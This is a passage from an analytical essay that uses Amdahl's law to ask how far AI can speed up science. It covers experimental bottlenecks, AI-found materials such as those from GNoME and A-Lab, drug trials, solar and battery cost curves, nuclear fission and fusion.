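A tenfold speedup requires both extremely fast thinking and laboratory work 25 times as fast as today's. The three months of biological waiting would then make up 83% of the project. Seven of the eight researchers thought the 25-fold figure was too high for running experiments, and seven thought the 100-fold figure was too high for coming up with hypotheses. The survey predates AI's mathematical results of 2026, which make the objection about hypotheses look weaker than the one about experiments.

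*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also uses Amdahl's law and gets a tenfold speedup, but its bottleneck is different. It assumes that 90% of scientific work is routine, including running experiments, and that the other 10% is a chain of insights that adding more AI agents can't shorten. Its result therefore does little to confirm Amodei's estimate. The 90% is also an assumption, and AI that thinks faster than people could presumably shorten the chain of insights too.

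### Ways to shorten the experiments

The time a project spends on experiments is roughly the number of rounds that must be done in sequence multiplied by the length of each round. In the ten-year example, the three years of experiments might consist of 12 rounds of three months. If AI could halve the number of rounds and automated equipment could halve the length of each, the experiments would take nine months and the whole project about ten, a twelvefold speedup.

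Running trials in parallel saves time. If a laboratory wants to test 100 catalysts and each test takes a month, doing them one at a time takes more than eight years, while 100 reactors could finish in a month. Extra reactors cost money, however, and they don't help if each test depends on the result of the last.

Choosing experiments better also reduces the number of rounds needed. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare a hypothesis with more earlier results than any person could read, and so design a more informative next experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the main constraint, it would make sense to devote millions of years' worth of AI labor to designing the best ones and analyzing their results.

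Early evidence is mixed on how AI affects what researchers choose to study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by about 5%. But it also cites evidence that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

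AlphaFold is the best example of simulation replacing experiments. Biologists once had to work out each protein's structure in the laboratory, but AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. It learned from structures that biologists had measured over decades, so fields without such measurements will have to collect them first. Researchers will still need new measurements to learn where a simulation goes wrong.

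Automated laboratories can shorten each round of experiments and run more experiments in it. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person working by hand. It did this mainly by handling 16 samples at a time and working around the clock, since robots don't make the reactions faster. A whole project can speed up much less than its experiments do. One company that rents out automated laboratories says it produces data 90 times as fast, in a day instead of three months, but that the time to publication only halves, from about two years to one. Automated materials laboratories face similar limits.

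### Fields that need few experiments and fields that need many

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects fields to speed up at different rates, depending on how easily researchers can check results.

| Field | How researchers test an idea | Main cause of delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | A computer checks the proof | Finding the proof |
| Weather forecasting | They compare forecasts with past and future weather | Chaos and gaps in measurement |
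| Laboratory biology | They experiment on cells and animals | Growth and reaction times |
| Drug development | They treat patients and follow them | Recruitment and follow-up |

Mathematics shows what happens when research is limited only by thinking. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was widely considered the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Alpöge still contributed ideas, guiding the search from a simpler setting, and he credited Claude with a crucial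 suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

AI is also producing results in bulk. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. In September, OpenAI had used as many as 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

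Theoretical computer science has had a similar burst of new results. One public table lists the largest known networks for 126 combinations of limits on how many links each point may have and how many steps may separate any two points. Researchers replaced records 192 times between January and early October 2026, improving 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben cautions that the update log is incomplete and does not prove that AI caused the surge.

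Even in mathematics, other delays appear after AI has done the thinking. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts lack computer-checked proofs and may contain errors. The Riemann proof has no version that people can read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Weather forecasting falls between mathematics and medicine. Forecasters can't experiment on the atmosphere, but they have decades of measurements and can check their forecasts against new weather every day. AI models trained on those records can match or beat conventional simulations while using far less computing power. Chaos limits how much further ahead they can predict. If small errors double every two days, for example, halving the error in the starting measurements extends a useful forecast by only two days,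 and making the error a thousand times smaller extends it by about 20. Better measurements would require more instruments as well as better AI.

Drug development depends far more on experiments. One example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to identify the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that the company went from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, when this usually takes at least five or six years.

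The drug then had to go through trials, which could move only as fast as the disease progressed. In the Phase 2a trial, researchers measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, this had risen by an average of 98 milliliters in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fallen by 20 milliliters in those on a placebo. The result is promising but uncertain, with 95% intervals of 11 to 186 for that dose and −116 to 76 for the placebo, according to AJMC, a medical news outlet. AJMC also says the researchers called for longer and larger trials.

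In July 2026, Insilico Medicine announced the start of its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. Even if recruitment, analysis and approval were instant, the follow-up would still take a year. AI can help with the other steps, for example by searching medical records for suitable patients.

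Better drugs would also speed up trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. As a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well. But AI would speed up trials this way only if it found much more effective drugs, and rentosertib's results so far don't show such a large effect.

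### From mathematics to engineering

AI's success in mathematics shows that it can do original reasoning at the highest level, and in large quantities. Engineers need much of the same reasoning to calculate loads, write simulations and search through possible designs. So it is reasonable to expect the thinking part of an engineering project to shrink dramatically, as it did in the ten-year example.

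A proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct because mathematicians have written down all the rules. Testing a machine is different because engineers don't have a complete set of rules for the physical world. A battery can perform perfectly in a simulation and then fail after a year because of an impurity that the simulation left out. Chip design is closer to mathematics because engineers can simulate a circuit accurately before making it, but they can't simulate most machines that well.

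Understanding also matters more in engineering than in mathematics. While mathematicians can accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true before they understand why, engineers usually need to know why a design works so they can judge how it will behave in untested conditions.

DeBardeleben agrees that AI smart enough to produce all these ideas would also make it easier to decide which to test and to interpret the results, but points out that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement nobody has made. In the paper's imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow them down to 40. The program chooses six to make, but the instrument that tests them has time for only two. With twice as many agents, the search could start from 20,000 compositions, but the instrument could still test only two.

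## Can AI bring new materials into use within twenty years?

Even if one of the two samples in DeBardeleben's imaginary search passed its test, the material would still be years away from use. Engineers would have to work out how to make it by the ton, customers would want proof that it lasts, and someone would have to pay for the factories. AI now does much of the work of predicting which compounds could exist and helps researchers make and measure them. It has so far helped less with the later steps, which have usually taken longer.

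| Step | What happens | Where AI helps most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Researchers calculate which arrangements of atoms should be stable and useful | Nearly all of it |
| Synthesis | They make a few grams | Choosing recipes and running them day and night |
| Measurement | They check the structure and properties | Operating instruments and reading the results |
| Scale-up | Engineers find a process that works by the ton | Simulating and tuning the process |
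| Qualification | Customers test whether the material lasts in a product | Predicting failures from early data |
| Production | Companies finance and build plants | Design work, but little of the construction |

### Predicting which compounds can exist

A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has lower energy. Materials scientists say a stable compound lies on the convex hull. A compound above the hull should eventually break down. They calculate the energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics.

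DFT is too slow to check hundreds of millions of candidates, so researchers train AI models on its results. One kind of model predicts how strongly the atoms in a crystal push and pull on each other, and a program then moves the atoms until the forces balance, which takes seconds. Generative models propose the crystals to check, given a list of elements or a desired property. With tools like these, Li, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, screened 2.4 million crystals in the equivalent of 28 hours on a single chip, or about 24 a second.

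The predictions inherit DFT's errors. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) states that calculated energies are typically wrong by tens of millielectronvolts per atom, which is about the margin by which most compounds are stable.

The calculations also describe crystals at absolute zero, but furnaces make them at high temperatures. Pires and colleagues asked an AI agent for a new solar-cell material, and its first pick was SrSnS₂, a compound of strontium, tin and sulfur. Making it from two simpler sulfides releases only 6 meV per atom. Heat favors disorder, and letting the strontium and tin atoms swap places at random lowers the free energy by about ½kT ln 2 per atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 800°C this is 32 meV, so a furnace would probably produce a disordered mixture, and the agent dropped the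 idea.

### GNoME, A-Lab and the disowned MIT paper

According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures in 2023 and identified 380,000 of them as stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list the following year and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Thousands of entries contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical purpose.

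At the same time, the developers of A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, California, made a bolder claim. They reported that its robots, which mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays, had made 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), Leeman and colleagues reexamined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share sites in the crystal at random, whereas the predictions had given each element its own sites. Most of the rest had appeared in earlier papers.

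A-Lab's developers later corrected the count to 36 of 57. They explained that the targets were new to their prediction software and that they had counted partly disordered versions as successes. Making dozens of compounds without human help was still an achievement, but the lab was weak at identifying what its robots had made.

A third claim has been discredited, and its figures should carry no weight. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, reported that an AI tool had led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation at a company laboratory with more than 1,000 scientists. Many people cited it as evidence that AI was already speeding up invention. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

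### New compounds made since 2025

In a stricter test of predictions, Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They counted a success only if the compound was new and had the predicted ordered structure. Three met both conditions. Five other attempts produced ordered compounds but failed the test, three of them because chemists had already reported the compounds. The three new compounds are all mostly platinum by weight, and the experiment did not test whether they were useful.

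Quick checks could have prevented most of the failures. Eleven of the 34 candidates had a low predicted chance of disorder, were predicted to be more stable than any combination of other compounds in one large database, and had no vibrations that would make the structure collapse. Eight of those eleven formed ordered compounds, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers found this pattern after seeing the results, so the checks still need to be tested on new candidates. But a high success rate is possible, because Gautier and colleagues had earlier made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by staying within one well-understood chemical family.

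Some groups have gone further and measured a useful property. Li and colleagues narrowed their 2.4 million crystals to 68,000 candidates, then made four new superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. The best works up to 6.5 kelvin (K), or 6.5 degrees above absolute zero. Niobium-titanium, the standard wire in hospital scanners since the last century, works up to about 9 K. The Xinhua report *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体* (朱 and 徐, 2026) describes two other superconductors that an international team, including Aalto University in Finland, found using AI, then made and confirmed by experiment. These results show that AI can find working superconductors, but not yet ones better than those already in use.

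Microsoft's generative model, MatterGen, is designed to propose crystals with a chosen property. Its developers specified a resistance to compression, made one of the compounds it proposed, TaCr₂O₆, and measured a value within 20% of the target. However, Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had made the disordered form of this compound in 1971.

Language models can now propose materials too, but often without a workable way to make them. The startup Discovered Materials asked seven models to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help cool stacked computer chips. All seven found candidates that looked good in simulation, according to the company's *Material Discovery Bench*. But an automated grader judged that only one of more than 500 candidates had a recipe worth trying, EconoTimes reported in *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for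 Chip Research in August* (2026).

Better data may help with recipes for making materials. Pires and colleagues gave their agent a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions between 193,416 stable compounds. For barium titanate, a common electronic ceramic, 688,006 pairs of ingredients would put all their barium and titanium into the product, but only 284 would leave a byproduct that a laboratory could easily remove. Choosing among recipes is harder than listing them. When the researchers ranked reactions by the energy released, they did worse than chance at identifying the ingredients chemists use, because the most energetic reactions involve substances that chemists avoid handling in air.

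With these tools, the agent took 4 minutes and 20 seconds to replace SrSnS₂ with a better candidate, Sr₂ZnP₂. Chemists had made this compound once, in 2011, but the agent found no record of a solar cell that used it. Later calculations supported the agent's estimate of how well the compound would absorb sunlight. Its performance in a solar cell is still unknown.

### Robot laboratories

The most useful robot laboratories choose each experiment in light of earlier results, a method called active learning. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes several, including CAMEO, which looks for links between a material's composition, structure and properties. After each round, a model estimates how well every untried recipe will work (μ) and how uncertain that estimate is (σ). One common rule is to try the recipe with the highest score:

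score = μ + κσ

The number κ sets how much the laboratory favors uncertain recipes. Suppose the model predicts a conductivity of 10, give or take 1, for one battery electrolyte and 8, give or take 4, for another. With κ = 1, their scores are 11 and 12, so the laboratory tries the second. It is probably worse than the first but could be much better, and testing it will improve the model more.

Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, the robots often stop until a graduate student logs in to fix it. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026) describes a company, spun out of its 50 robot laboratories at the University of Toronto, that finds cooling fluids for data centers about 100 times faster than conventional methods. The whole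 path to a product speeds up far less because, as Amdahl's law implies, the steps that have not been accelerated limit the overall gain.

Faster synthesis has made measurement the next bottleneck. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led GNoME, founded Periodic Labs, whose small powder laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could interpret. In 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus also complains that published papers omit crucial details and almost never report failures, which leaves AI little to learn from. In September 2026 the company released Neon, a model that interprets X-ray patterns and outperformed GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark. If Neon works as well on unfamiliar compounds, it could help prevent mistakes like A-Lab's.

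As of June 2026, Periodic had paying customers in the chip industry but hadn't demonstrated a scientific breakthrough, according to Contrary Research. Lila Sciences, a competitor that also works in biology, has reported finding catalysts for making hydrogen without platinum-group metals. On December 1, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a program that will use Lila's laboratories to test coolants, fuels and packaging (Newsroom America, 2026). Another startup, CuspAI, has raised $450 million and recruited more than 45 partners, including Nvidia and Meta (Dina, 2026). Partners that buy materials could shorten the later steps by setting requirements early and testing samples themselves.

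### From grams to tons

A recipe that works for a gram of material can fail for a ton, because a large furnace heats powder less evenly and industrial ingredients contain more impurities. AI can simulate some of these effects and tune a pilot plant as it runs. It can also rule out recipes with expensive ingredients before anyone tries them. But someone still has to build the pilot plant, and each trial there uses more material and time than a laboratory test.

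Qualification takes time because customers want to know how a material ages. A battery that has to survive 3,000 charges takes about two years to test at four charges a day, and testing 100 batteries at once takes just as long.

Predicting a test's result from its early data could save much of that time. In 2019, researchers from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute trained a model on 124 commercial lithium-ion cells, some of which lasted more than 2,000 charges. It used only the first 100 charges to predict how long cells would last, with an average error of about 9%. But all the cells were of one type. A new material may fail in a way that no earlier battery did, and customers have good reason to distrust a prediction about it until some samples have grown old.

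### Four materials and their delays

A new material sometimes can't be used until something else is invented. John Goodenough's group at Oxford demonstrated lithium cobalt oxide, the cathode (positive electrode) in the first lithium-ion batteries, in 1980, but a safe battery also needed a suitable negative electrode. Akira Yoshino found one made of carbon in 1985, and Sony began selling the battery in 1991. AI might have found the carbon electrode within months.

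Goodenough's group described a cheaper cathode material, lithium iron phosphate, in 1997. The material conducted electricity poorly until researchers coated its particles with carbon, around 1999. Power tools with lithium iron phosphate batteries went on sale in about 2006, and by 2024 these batteries made up nearly half of the electric-car battery market. Patent disputes, competition from cathodes that stored more energy, and the need for huge factories account for much of the delay after 2006. AI research tools would have done little to solve these problems.

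Perovskite solar cells had a different delay. Chemists made the key compound, methylammonium lead iodide, in 1978, but nobody published a solar cell based on it until 2009. That cell converted 3.8% of sunlight into electricity, and its liquid electrolyte soon destroyed it. Versions without the liquid reached about 10% in 2012, and Oxford PV shipped the first commercial panels combining perovskite with silicon in 2024. AI could have removed much of the 31-year wait, since finding compounds that absorb the right light now takes one database query. It would have had more trouble making the cells durable enough for buyers, who expect solar panels to last 25 years.

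The main difficulty with high-temperature superconducting tape was manufacturing it. In 1987 physicists found a ceramic, yttrium barium copper oxide, that superconducts up to about 93 K, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. But it is brittle, and current flows badly between crystal grains that point in different directions. In 1991 a Japanese team found a way to line up the grains on a metal strip, and companies were selling long tapes by about 2006. AI might not have discovered the ceramic, because physicists still don't agree on why it superconducts at such high temperatures. But robot laboratories could have sped up the long search for good conditions for coating the strip.

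To estimate how much time AI would have saved, suppose it had cut the time needed to solve the main research problem by 80% and the time from that solution to a first product by half.

| Material | Shown to work | Main research problem solved | First product | Actual time | Time with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithium cobalt oxide | 1980 | 1985 | 1991 | 11 years | 4 years |
| Lithium iron phosphate | 1997 | 1999 | 2006 | 9 years | 4 years |
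| Perovskite solar cells | 2009 | 2012 | 2024 | 15 years | 7 years |
| Superconducting tape | 1987 | 1991 | 2006 | 19 years | 8 years |

Halving the later phase is probably optimistic, because durability tests take so long. Even with that halving, only the two cathodes would reach a first product in under five years, and the sign of transformation proposed earlier was mass production within five years. Lithium iron phosphate took 18 years after its first product to win half of its market.

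Three of these four compounds had also long been known when someone found their most important use. Lithium iron phosphate occurs naturally, as the mineral triphylite. AI may therefore find useful materials sooner by searching known compounds for new uses, as the agent did with Sr₂ZnP₂, than by adding millions of new structures to a database.

### Materials for 2035 and for the 2040s

To matter by 2035, a material probably has to work in the laboratory already or fit into existing factories with few changes. Better battery cathodes and electrolytes are strong candidates, because manufacturers can often use them on existing production lines. Coolants and catalysts are also strong candidates, because laboratories can test them quickly and customers can try them in equipment they already own. New chip materials could also arrive by then, since a chip needs only a thin film of them and a small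 plant could supply many factories.

Perovskite panels and superconducting tape are already on sale. AI's main contribution to both by 2035 would be to make them last longer and cost less to manufacture. Tape makers also have a growing number of customers who develop fusion magnets.

Materials that carry heavy loads or protect people will take longer. A new alloy for jet engines or nuclear reactors has to withstand years of heat, stress or radiation, and regulators will want evidence from real tests. An alloy that AI discovered in 2030 would probably not be in common use until the 2040s. Molecular-scale manufacturing, which would build materials from individual molecules, is even more speculative.

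A room-temperature superconductor would be the most valuable discovery, because it could carry electricity without losses or cooling. The best confirmed material at normal pressure superconducts only below about 135 K (−138°C), and nobody knows whether a room-temperature superconductor is possible. If a robot laboratory found one in 2032, and it were as hard to turn into wire as the ceramic of 1987, the first wire would go on sale in about 2040, even at the table's faster pace.

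## Could energy become cheap and plentiful by the 2040s?

Electricity could become cheap without a room-temperature superconductor. Solar panels already produce power for less than most other new plants, and batteries can store it for the evening. Much of the remaining cost comes from delivering power reliably, which requires wires and equipment that take years to build. Cheap energy by the 2040s therefore depends more on construction than on new science, at least in sunny countries.

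Electricity also has to replace other fuels before it can make energy as a whole cheap. It supplies only about a fifth of the energy that homes, factories and vehicles use. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that governments at the November 2026 climate talks failed to adopt a goal of raising that share to 35% by 2035. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, expects renewables to become the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s.

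### Generating power and delivering it

Suppose a customer pays a delivered price of $150 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The split below is illustrative.

| Part of the price, per MWh | Now | Generation and storage at half the cost | Free generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | $60 | $30 | $0 |
| Storage and backup | $30 | $15 | $30 |
| Wires and customer service | $60 | $60 | $60 |
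| Total | $150 | $105 | $90 |

Even if generation were free, this customer's price would fall by only 40%, less than the halving proposed earlier as a sign of transformation. The costs that don't fall limit the total saving, as in Amdahl's law.

Batteries can store afternoon solar power to meet evening demand. In December 2025, the think tank Ember concluded that batteries had become cheap enough to make solar power available on demand, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply*. By Ember's figures, solar power cost about $43 per MWh, and a battery used every day added $65 for each MWh stored. Storing half of the output brought the average cost to about $76 per MWh.

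Batteries are a very expensive way to store summer power for winter, because a battery costs about the same each year however often its owner uses it. Storage plants in most Chinese regions run only 150 to 250 cycles a year (陆, 2026, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*). At 200 cycles a year, Ember's $65 becomes about $119, and at one cycle a year it becomes nearly $24,000. Countries with dark winters will therefore also need wind, hydropower, nuclear power, gas or fuels made from surplus electricity.

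### Solar panels and batteries in 2026

The world added 605 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026). On average, 1 GW of panels produces roughly an eighth as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor, which generates about 1 GW around the clock. Solar output reached about 2,800 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million MWh) in 2025, more than double its 2022 level and over 8% of the world's electricity.

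Growth in solar installations is slowing, however. PV Tech reports that the trade body SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW of new solar capacity in 2025, up 12% after rises of 85% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, and forecasts that installations will fall in 2026. Many leading Chinese manufacturers have been selling panels at a loss, so today's prices may be lower than the industry can sustain.

Battery prices rose in 2026, for only the second time since the research firm BloombergNEF began tracking them in 2010. The average battery pack cost $117 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, up 5% (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*). The price of packs for stationary storage rose 23% to $89, as demand soared and taxes and tariffs went up. The average pack cost $88 in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America, where tariffs and more local production raised prices.

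The 2026 increase in battery pack prices will probably be brief. Storage packs became 45% cheaper in 2025, according to ESS News' *BNEF*, and the average pack still costs 92% less than in 2010 after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). The price of lithium carbonate, a key ingredient, has since dropped by more than half, and 陆 reports that BloombergNEF expects cheaper packs in 2027. Higher prices haven't deterred buyers. Colthorpe reports in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* (2026) that BloombergNEF expects total storage capacity to reach 3,100 GW by 2036.

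### Forecasts from the learning curve

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) shows that only some energy technologies get cheaper over time. After inflation, fossil fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago, because drillers and miners improve their methods but use up the easiest deposits. Nuclear power has become more expensive. Solar power, wind power and batteries have become roughly 10% cheaper every year for several decades.

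Solar output grew 44% a year on average over 30 years, so it doubled every 1.9 years. A 10% yearly fall in cost then implies a learning rate of about 18%. Direct estimates for solar panels and battery packs are mostly close to 20%.

Way and colleagues use the learning curve to estimate a range of possible costs. For each future year, their program lowers the cost according to how much cumulative output has grown. It then adds a random shock based on how erratic the technology's costs have been. Running the program many times shows how far costs could stray from the trend.

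Researchers tested this method on 50 technologies by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from past dates, using only the data available at each date. In about 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. Models used for climate policy did far worse on solar power, projecting that its costs would fall 2.6% a year in the 2010s when they fell 15% a year.

In their fast scenario, the world stops using fossil fuels by about 2050, when solar power has a 95% chance of costing between $2 and $40 per MWh. At a discount rate of 1.4%, this scenario is expected to cost $12 trillion less up to 2070 than staying with fossil fuels. A scenario led by nuclear power costs about $25 trillion more. They had too little data to forecast grid costs, so they assumed the cost per unit would stay flat.

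The forecasts have held up moderately well so far. Solar output has grown more than 26% a year since 2022, which is fast but well below the earlier 44%. Battery pack prices fell from $151 per kWh in 2022 to $117 in 2026, or about 6% a year before adjusting for inflation. Panels have become much cheaper, but the cost of power from large new solar plants fell only from about $49 per MWh in 2022 to $43 in 2024, partly because panels are now a small share of the total cost. Progress has been slower than the long-run trend, but four years is too short a period to reject forecasts with such wide ranges.

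Suppose cumulative solar capacity doubles three more times, from about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025 to 22,400 GW. At today's average output, the panels would generate about 22,000 TWh a year, nearly four-fifths of the electricity the world used in 2025. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, solar electricity would fall from $43 to $22 per MWh. At the same rate, three doublings of battery production would cut the price of a storage pack from $89 to $46 per kWh.

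The timing depends on how fast yearly additions grow:

| Growth in yearly additions | Third doubling complete | Additions in that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2058 | 605 GW |
| 10% a year | 2040 | about 2,500 GW |
| 20% a year | 2036 | about 4,500 GW |

The IEA's 2025 outlook projected slower growth than any of these rows, with solar additions averaging about 540 GW a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. At that rate, installed capacity would double only about one and a half times by 2035, making solar power 29% cheaper. Factories could make many more panels than that, so the pace depends mainly on how quickly customers can buy them and grids can connect them.

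### Advanced nuclear fission

Fission reactors already supply about 9% of the world's electricity, day and night and in every season. Their main problem in Europe and North America is cost. The two reactors finished at Vogtle, Georgia, in 2023 and 2024 were seven years late and cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt. Chinese companies usually finish a reactor in about six years, at perhaps a fifth of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt. They build the same few designs repeatedly, with experienced crews.

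Developers of advanced reactors hope to cut costs by using smaller, simpler designs and building more of each reactor in factories. In 2025 Ontario approved construction of the first of four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington, due around 2030. The budget for all four is C$20.9 billion, or about US$12,500 per kilowatt, so these early small reactors are budgeted at almost as much per kilowatt as Vogtle cost. TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, plans to open a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in the early 2030s.

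Technology companies have signed contracts to buy power from small reactors, although some are conditional (Kauf, 2026, *Key questions on energy and AI*). Their orders could pay for the expensive first units. But costs will fall only if developers build the same design dozens of times, so advanced fission is a technology for the 2040s rather than the 2030s.

### Fusion's three thresholds

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be a plasma, an electrically charged gas, heated to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. Announcements of a fusion "breakthrough" can refer to any of three thresholds.

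Net energy gain in the plasma means the fuel releases more energy than the heating systems put into it. Q is the ratio of the energy released to the energy put in, so the threshold for net gain is Q = 1.

Net electricity means the whole plant produces more electricity than it uses, which usually takes a much higher Q. Suppose a plant heats its plasma with 50 megawatts and reaches Q = 10. The fusion power is 500 megawatts, the total heat is 550, and a steam turbine that is 40% efficient turns this into 220 megawatts of electricity. If the heating systems are also 40% efficient, they use 125 megawatts, and magnets and pumps might use another 50. That leaves 45 megawatts to sell. This plant would need a Q of almost 8 to break even.

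Competitive cost means that customers would choose the power over the alternatives. A plant could produce net electricity for decades without ever getting there.

| Program | Progress | Next goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Ignition Facility, US | Passed Q = 1 in 2022, using lasers | Research, with no power plant planned |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, US | Building SPARC, a test reactor | First plasma in 2027, then Q above 1; a 400-megawatt plant in the early 2030s |
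| Helion, US | Reported 150 million degrees in its Polaris machine in early 2026 | Net electricity; at least 50 megawatts for Microsoft, starting in 2028 |
| BEST, China | Under construction in Hefei | Completion in 2027, then Q above 1 |
| ITER, an international project in France | Under construction | Research from 2034 and deuterium–tritium fuel from 2039, aiming for Q = 10 |
| STEP, UK | In design | Net electricity around 2040 |

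In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule, which released 3.15 megajoules through fusion. By 2025, the facility had produced 8.6 megajoules from a 2.08-megajoule laser shot. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the facility is far from producing net electricity, and no fusion plant yet sells power.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spinoff from MIT, has the most conventional plan of the private companies. Its machine, SPARC, is a tokamak, which confines plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Physicists have studied tokamaks since the 1950s. SPARC's main novelty is its magnets, which are made from the superconducting tape described earlier and are strong enough to let the machine be much smaller than ITER.

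Helion's approach is riskier. Its machine squeezes pulses of plasma and is designed to recover electricity directly from the magnetic field instead of boiling water. If it recovers nearly all the energy it puts in, it could produce net electricity even with Q below 1. But Helion has published few measurements, and many physicists doubt the 2028 date.

Even a successful fusion test reactor would leave engineering problems that take years of operation to solve. Neutrons from the reaction damage the reactor's walls, and no test facility can yet reproduce that damage at full strength. A 1 GW plant would burn about 55 kilograms of tritium a year, more than the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own from lithium. Most designs also need a steam turbine, a generator and a grid connection. If the first plants run in the mid-2030s, fusion could supply a noticeable share of electricity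 in the late 2040s, but it would have to compete on cost with the solar power and batteries available by then.

### What AI has contributed to fusion

AI has been most useful in controlling plasma, which can twist out of shape within milliseconds. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller by trial and error in a simulator, then used it to run a real tokamak in Lausanne. The controller adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second, produced several different plasma shapes, and briefly held two separate plasmas at once. Engineers had previously designed a set of controllers for each new shape.

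In 2024, a team led by Princeton researchers trained a model on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict a disturbance called a tearing instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second AI system then adjusted the plasma to avoid the instability. Large tokamaks need this kind of warning because a sudden loss of control over the plasma can damage the machine.

Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, partners since 2025, use a fast simulator called TORAX to test ways of running the SPARC reactor before it switches on. This could save months of experiments and help SPARC reach a high energy gain (Q) sooner. AI has done less for wall materials and tritium production, where researchers lack the measurements that a simulator would need.

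### Why building takes so long

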